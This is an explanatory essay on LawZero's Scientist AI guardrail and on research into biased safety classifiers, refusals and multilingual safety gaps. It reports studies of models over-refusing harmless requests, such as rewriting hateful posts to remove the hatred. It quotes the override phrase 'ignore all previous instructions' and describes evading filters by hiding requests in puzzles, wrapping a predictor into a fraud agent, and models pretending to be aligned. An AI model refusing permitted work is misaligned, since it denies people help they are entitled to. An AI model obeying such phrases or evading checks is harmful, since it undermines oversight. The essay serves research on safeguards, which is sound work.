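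The guardrail estimates how much an answer would add to the danger, which is close to what researchers mean by uplift. This is a better test than that of most filters, which classify requests and answers by whether they resemble forbidden material. In principle, the guardrail could release a fact found in standard textbooks and withhold an obscure one that an attacker needs.

But uplift is very hard to estimate. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could not establish whether AI helped or hindered novices. A predictor trained on such evidence should also be very uncertain, so the designers would have to decide whether to block answers whose risk is unclear.

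It also can't know what a user intends. In the virus example, the guardrail obstructs one would-be attacker by turning away 999 other people. A user could say that she works on vaccines, but the system would treat this as a claim that might or might not be true. Mattsson and colleagues proved that any adviser that does not know who is reading has this problem, so an honest predictor has it too.

Scientist AI may be harder to trick with instructions. If a user writes "ignore all previous instructions", the system records only that someone wrote those words and is not trained to obey them. For the same reason, text hidden on a web page should influence it less. LawZero says this needs more study, and the proof does not cover hostile questions or hidden instructions.

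Someone could also build an agent out of the predictor. A simple program could list 50 possible next steps in a fraud, use the predictor to estimate each one's chance of success, carry out the best one and repeat. The program would then be pursuing the fraudster's goals, even though the predictor still had none. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't rule out using the predictor in an agent. In 2025 they proposed having another copy of Scientist AI check each prediction, and withholding any prediction that would influence the world in ways that break ethical guidelines. That might stop an obvious fraud, but it could miss one split into steps that each look harmless.

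All of this depends on the guardrail staying in place. The guardrail is separate code around the predictor, so anyone with a copy of the weights could leave it out. A published or stolen Scientist AI would then give anyone accurate forecasts, including about which attacks would work. Developers could also remove some dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data, but a predictor trained on less information about toxins is also worse at detecting dangerous questions about them.

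### Can a weaker system guard a stronger one?

According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is to build a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, which is more modest than building a new kind of AI.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) shows, using assumptions from cryptography, that such an external filter cannot always recognise a harmful request if it has less computing power than the model it protects. Roughly, an attacker can hide the request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not, so the filter cannot tell the disguised request from a harmless one.

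The result shows that such attacks can exist, not that they are common or that filters are useless. It matters less for Scientist AI when the predictor checks its own answers, because the guard is then as powerful as the system it guards. It matters more for the tool LawZero wants to sell or give to other companies, whose models may be larger than LawZero's. The tool could refuse anything it cannot understand, but then it would also block honest users who send encrypted files or difficult mathematics.

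A guardrail of equal power would be expensive. Each answer from Scientist AI requires at least three predictions, one for the answer, one for the harm with it, and one for the harm without it. Averaging over the Explainer's hypotheses takes even more computing. By comparison, Anthropic's latest classifiers add about 1% to the cost of running Claude. A company under pressure to cut costs might give the guardrail less computing power, and the theoretical limit would then apply.

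Bengio and colleagues argue that an honest predictor could match the predictive abilities of an ordinary language model with the same type of network, data and computing power, because the sorted records contain all the original text plus information about who said it. They have not tested this, and their argument does not include the resources needed to sort the data.

Timing is another concern, since companies are already deploying agents while LawZero is still developing its alternative. LawZero is therefore starting with the guardrail. An employee told The Logic that it might "at the end" have an entirely new model that could compete with ChatGPT or Claude. Bengio and colleagues also suggest retraining an existing language model with their objective, to get early evidence of whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately. But they would not use that model as the final system, because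 it would already have learned to imitate people.

Scientist AI could also make powerful people more powerful. An accurate forecaster is valuable to any government or company, and the owner decides which harms the guardrail should prevent. An authoritarian government could count a successful protest as one of those harms. Bengio and colleagues give the opposite example of a guardrail that tries to prevent one actor from gaining too much economic, political or computing power. But they describe the choice of harms as a difficult question about values and do not try to settle it.

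LawZero also points to its nonprofit status, which it says is meant to keep market and government pressures from compromising its work, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). That status may restrain LawZero, but it would not bind a government or company that copied the published design.

### From paper to working system

By December 2026, LawZero had published Scientist AI's design and safety argument, but no test showing that it reduces bias or misuse. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described Scientist AI as still in development.

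Funding is less of an obstacle for LawZero than it was. It started with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by the time the Gates Foundation gave it a grant for new benchmarks and algorithms, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In February 2026, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. The two countries made a joint commitment in September.

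The new money is for a larger international research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero is setting up the infrastructure with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. BetaKit reports that LawZero has "secured" C$300 million, but LawZero says the commitment is for "up to" that amount, so it could receive less.

Some of the most useful experiments could be done with small models. Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether a predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X", and whether its answers stay consistent when the wording or language changes. To adapt this to bias, researchers could train a small ordinary language model and a small predictor on the same text, after adding a false stereotype that hundreds of sources copy from one another. If the predictor became as confident in the stereotype as the language model, the design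 would have failed to prevent the kind of bias it seems best suited to prevent.

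## Do safeguards against one harm make another worse?

Some safeguards against one harm do make another worse. Most protections against misuse rely on software that classifies text as dangerous or abusive, and that software makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Finding those mistakes requires personal data and access to the system, which companies restrict to protect privacy and security.

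### When a group's name counts as abuse

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of tweets that people had labelled for abuse. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by users whose language was typical of either Black or white neighbourhoods. One classifier labelled 17% of the first group's tweets offensive and 6.5% of the second's. Some of this gap came from differences in vocabulary. When the researchers compared only tweets containing the same slur or swear word, most gaps shrank but didn't disappear.

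Abusers often name the group they are attacking, so a classifier can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse. Davidson and colleagues cite a test in which Google's Perspective tool gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man". The mistake can spread to language models. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that methods for making models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities.

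Filters on training data had a similar effect. The makers of C4, a widely used collection of web text, removed every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was originally written to keep a search engine's suggestions clean, and it included the word "sex". Counts in *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) imply that the list removed about 8% of all pages but 37% of those a classifier had labelled as African American English. The 37% figure is rough, because native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts they checked. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

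A chatbot's refusals can also depend on who seems to be asking. For *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Li, Chen and Saphra sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, most of them after a short introduction from an invented user. The model refused requests for restricted or illegal information more often when the user was young, female or Asian American. It refused liberals 76% of the time when they asked for conservative arguments and 40% of the time when they asked for liberal ones. For conservatives, the rates were 44% and 68%. Even supporting the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, made refusals more likely.

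The gaps between groups may have been smaller for real users. ChatGPT wrote the introductions, with only five for most groups, and the researchers kept only requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

### Do current safeguards still do this?

Filters meant to block harmful text can still worsen bias. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters for training data and three guardrail models, which check requests and answers. Four of the seven systems flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning people who aren't transgender. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of the first group and 43.6% of the second. Both rates are high because the comparison included only sentences that had already set off at least one filter.

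Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept about 90% of those that the systems flagged. That probably overstates how often the systems are wrong, since the researchers picked many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports a milder imbalance, in which filters for harmful text remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

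The same people can be harmed both when moderation flags harmless posts and when it misses hateful ones. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial services that detect hate speech. The services wrongly flagged harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including replies that argued against hatred. They also missed hatred expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people.

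The evidence on chatbots is more mixed. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues told 16 open-weight models to play people of various races, religions, genders and disabilities while rating how offensive a text was. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, but the much newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. Google's Gemma models refused more over time, from almost never in the first generation to 13% of the time in one second-generation model. Refusals were most common for Black characters, with white characters close behind, so any mention of race may have made the models cautious. The researchers think earlier work overestimated the effect of identity. But they didn't repeat the GPT-3.5 experiment, because they gave the identity to the model and that experiment gave it to the user.

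Models also protect some groups better than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested three models with requests for hateful text about 41 groups. The models refused more often when the target was Mexican or Jewish than when it was French or Taoist.

Refusals can obstruct people who are fighting abuse. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the hatred. Depending on the model and the set of posts, the models refused or added a lecture in 3% to 32% of cases. The share of posts attacking a nationality was 1.6 times as high among these cases as among the original posts. Translating English posts into Chinese, removing the hatred and translating them back cut the rate from 11.8% to 1.1%, which suggests that the safeguards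 were reacting to English wording.

### Safety in other languages

Safety training can make answers less useful even when the model doesn't refuse. To measure this, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open-weight models with copies from which someone had removed the internal signal for refusing. They asked 300 harmless but alarming-sounding questions in each of six languages, and another model judged which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" is how often the copy without safeguards won, and

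extra cost = safety cost in a language − safety cost in English

Averaged over Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, the loss of helpfulness from safeguards was 19.3 percentage points larger than in English for Gemma 3 and 10.9 points larger for Qwen 2.5. The difference was close to zero for Llama 3.3, and for Qwen 3 the loss was 10.3 points smaller than in English. Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who don't use English "consistently" lose more, but that holds clearly for only two of their four models. Qwen 3's safeguards seem to have worked less often outside English, so people using it in other languages got more helpful answers and less protection.

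*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested newer models in up to 60 languages and counted both kinds of error.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, English | Same requests, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
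| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

*Five of the eight models tested. The last column is an average across languages.*

Olmo appears perfectly safe when tested only in English. GPT-OSS is safe in every language, partly because it refuses so many harmless requests. Qwen3.5 rarely gave unsafe answers or refused harmless requests, though in a second test it refused 17% of harmless requests. The true rates of false refusal may be lower, since human raters agreed only 65% of the time that a "harmless" request was harmless. Comparing languages is also difficult because refusals can take different forms in different languages, as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) points out.

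### Auditors need what privacy and security protect

Researchers can only find such gaps if they know which group a person or text belongs to. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests from one ethnic group and 2% from another. By a standard calculation, an auditor needs about 2,300 harmless requests from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company can supply them only if it records its users' ethnicity, and a thief or a hostile government could abuse those records.

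Auditors can instead guess which group each person belongs to. Davidson and colleagues had no record of anyone's race, so they used a model that other researchers had built from the locations of tweets and census data. Guessing still produces sensitive data about people who never agreed to it, and it hides part of the bias. If a filter wrongly flags 10% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size, and the auditor puts a fifth of each group in the other, the rates will appear to be 12% and 18%.

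The EU requires developers to delete such data after they correct a bias. This limits the danger, but a developer that later changes its model may have to collect the data again.

Keeping models secure can similarly conflict with giving outside researchers access to them. Hartmann and colleagues could send queries to the commercial services but couldn't look inside them to find out why they failed. Yoon and colleagues needed copies of the models without safeguards, which are just as useful to a criminal. Developers of closed models have good reason to withhold such copies, but doing so prevents outsiders from making the same measurement. One compromise is to let auditors work inside the company. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked inside OpenAI, but they had to let the company remove confidential information from their report.

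Identity checks add another barrier. A capable team in a poorer country may find it harder than one in London to meet Anthropic's conditions for verified access, though it is unclear how often that happens. Excluding such teams could also weaken safeguards. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10% of requests for false stories in Igbo, compared with 30% to 50% or more in many other languages. Researchers in Nigeria, where most Igbo speakers live, are well placed to find such gaps.

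### Do more layers help?

Companies often respond to a weak safeguard by adding another. As Dung and Mai's calculation showed, this helps a lot if the safeguards fail independently, but not at all if they always fail together.

Real safeguards probably fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. Suppose each safeguard fails against 10% of attacks, including 1% that use a trick that defeats every safeguard, and that failures are otherwise independent. Two safeguards then fail together in about 1.8% of attacks, and ten in about 1.0%. Adding more safeguards can't lower the rate below 1% because none of them stops the shared trick.

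Adding layers also causes more false alarms, because an honest request has to pass all of them. Independence makes layers more effective against attackers, but it also makes their false alarms add up. If ten independent filters each wrongly block 1% of one group's requests and 2% of another's, together they block 9.6% of the first group's requests and 18.3% of the second's. The gap between the groups grows from 1 percentage point to almost 9.

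Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions could make each of seven AI alignment methods fail. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker AI supervise a stronger one could all fail under the same five conditions, one of which is that the model learns early on to pretend to be aligned. Scientist AI avoids most of these conditions, but Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason not to use it. They call their analysis exploratory, and it covers catastrophic misalignment, not discrimination or fraud.

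Measures against bias and misuse plausibly share causes of failure too:

| Cause of failure | Measures it could defeat together | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or publishes the weights | Classifiers, account monitoring, identity checks, Scientist AI's guardrail | Filtered training data |
| The request is in a language with little training data | Refusal training, classifiers, keyword filters | Identity checks |
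| The user supplies the missing knowledge | Filtered training data, removable modules | Classifiers |
| The records are prejudiced or incomplete | Reweighing, group cutoffs, audits that use the same records | Comparison with independent data |

Researchers have measured few of these overlaps, but Stranisci and colleagues measured how far their systems agreed, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two of the three guardrails scored 0.60 with each other and about 0.50 with a list of sexual words that ignores context. Some of this agreement is probably shared error, because the students would have kept most of the flagged sentences they read. A developer could therefore remove harmless writing about transgender people before training, then block the finished model from producing it.

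### Safety beyond the model

Some engineers think safety is a property of the whole system of people, rules and software, and that it is a mistake to look for it in the model. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes this view, applying the work of Nancy Leveson, an expert on accidents in software-controlled systems. Removing measurable bias from a program that predicts crime, for example, doesn't break the feedback loop between police patrols and arrest records.

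Dobbe says that whoever controls a process needs four things: a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and an accurate understanding of it. He argues that the Dutch system for detecting benefits fraud lacked adequate safeguards, used illegitimate data and took no account of what a false accusation does to a family. A less biased score would have solved only part of the problem, because the tax authority would still have demanded full repayment of allowances over a missing signature.

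Companies that filter requests can have the same difficulty. They can see which requests they block, but without sensitive data they may not notice that a disproportionate share are harmless requests from one group.

Design still matters in the system view, because it determines what the people and rules around a model have to cope with. In one of Dobbe's examples, a driver in Florida died in 2016 when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. Tesla emphasised that drivers must stay alert. US investigators acknowledged human error, but also found that the car's design had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods and that its software couldn't recognise a crossing lorry. Dobbe suggests changing the design so that the software either detects such hazards or runs only in situations where its errors can't cause danger.

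The same reasoning applies to biased filters. A company could require human review before an automatic flag closes an account. The classifier would be as biased as before, but its mistakes would do less damage. A better classifier would still help by leaving reviewers fewer mistakes to catch, since they often miss them, as the doctors in the US hospital study did.
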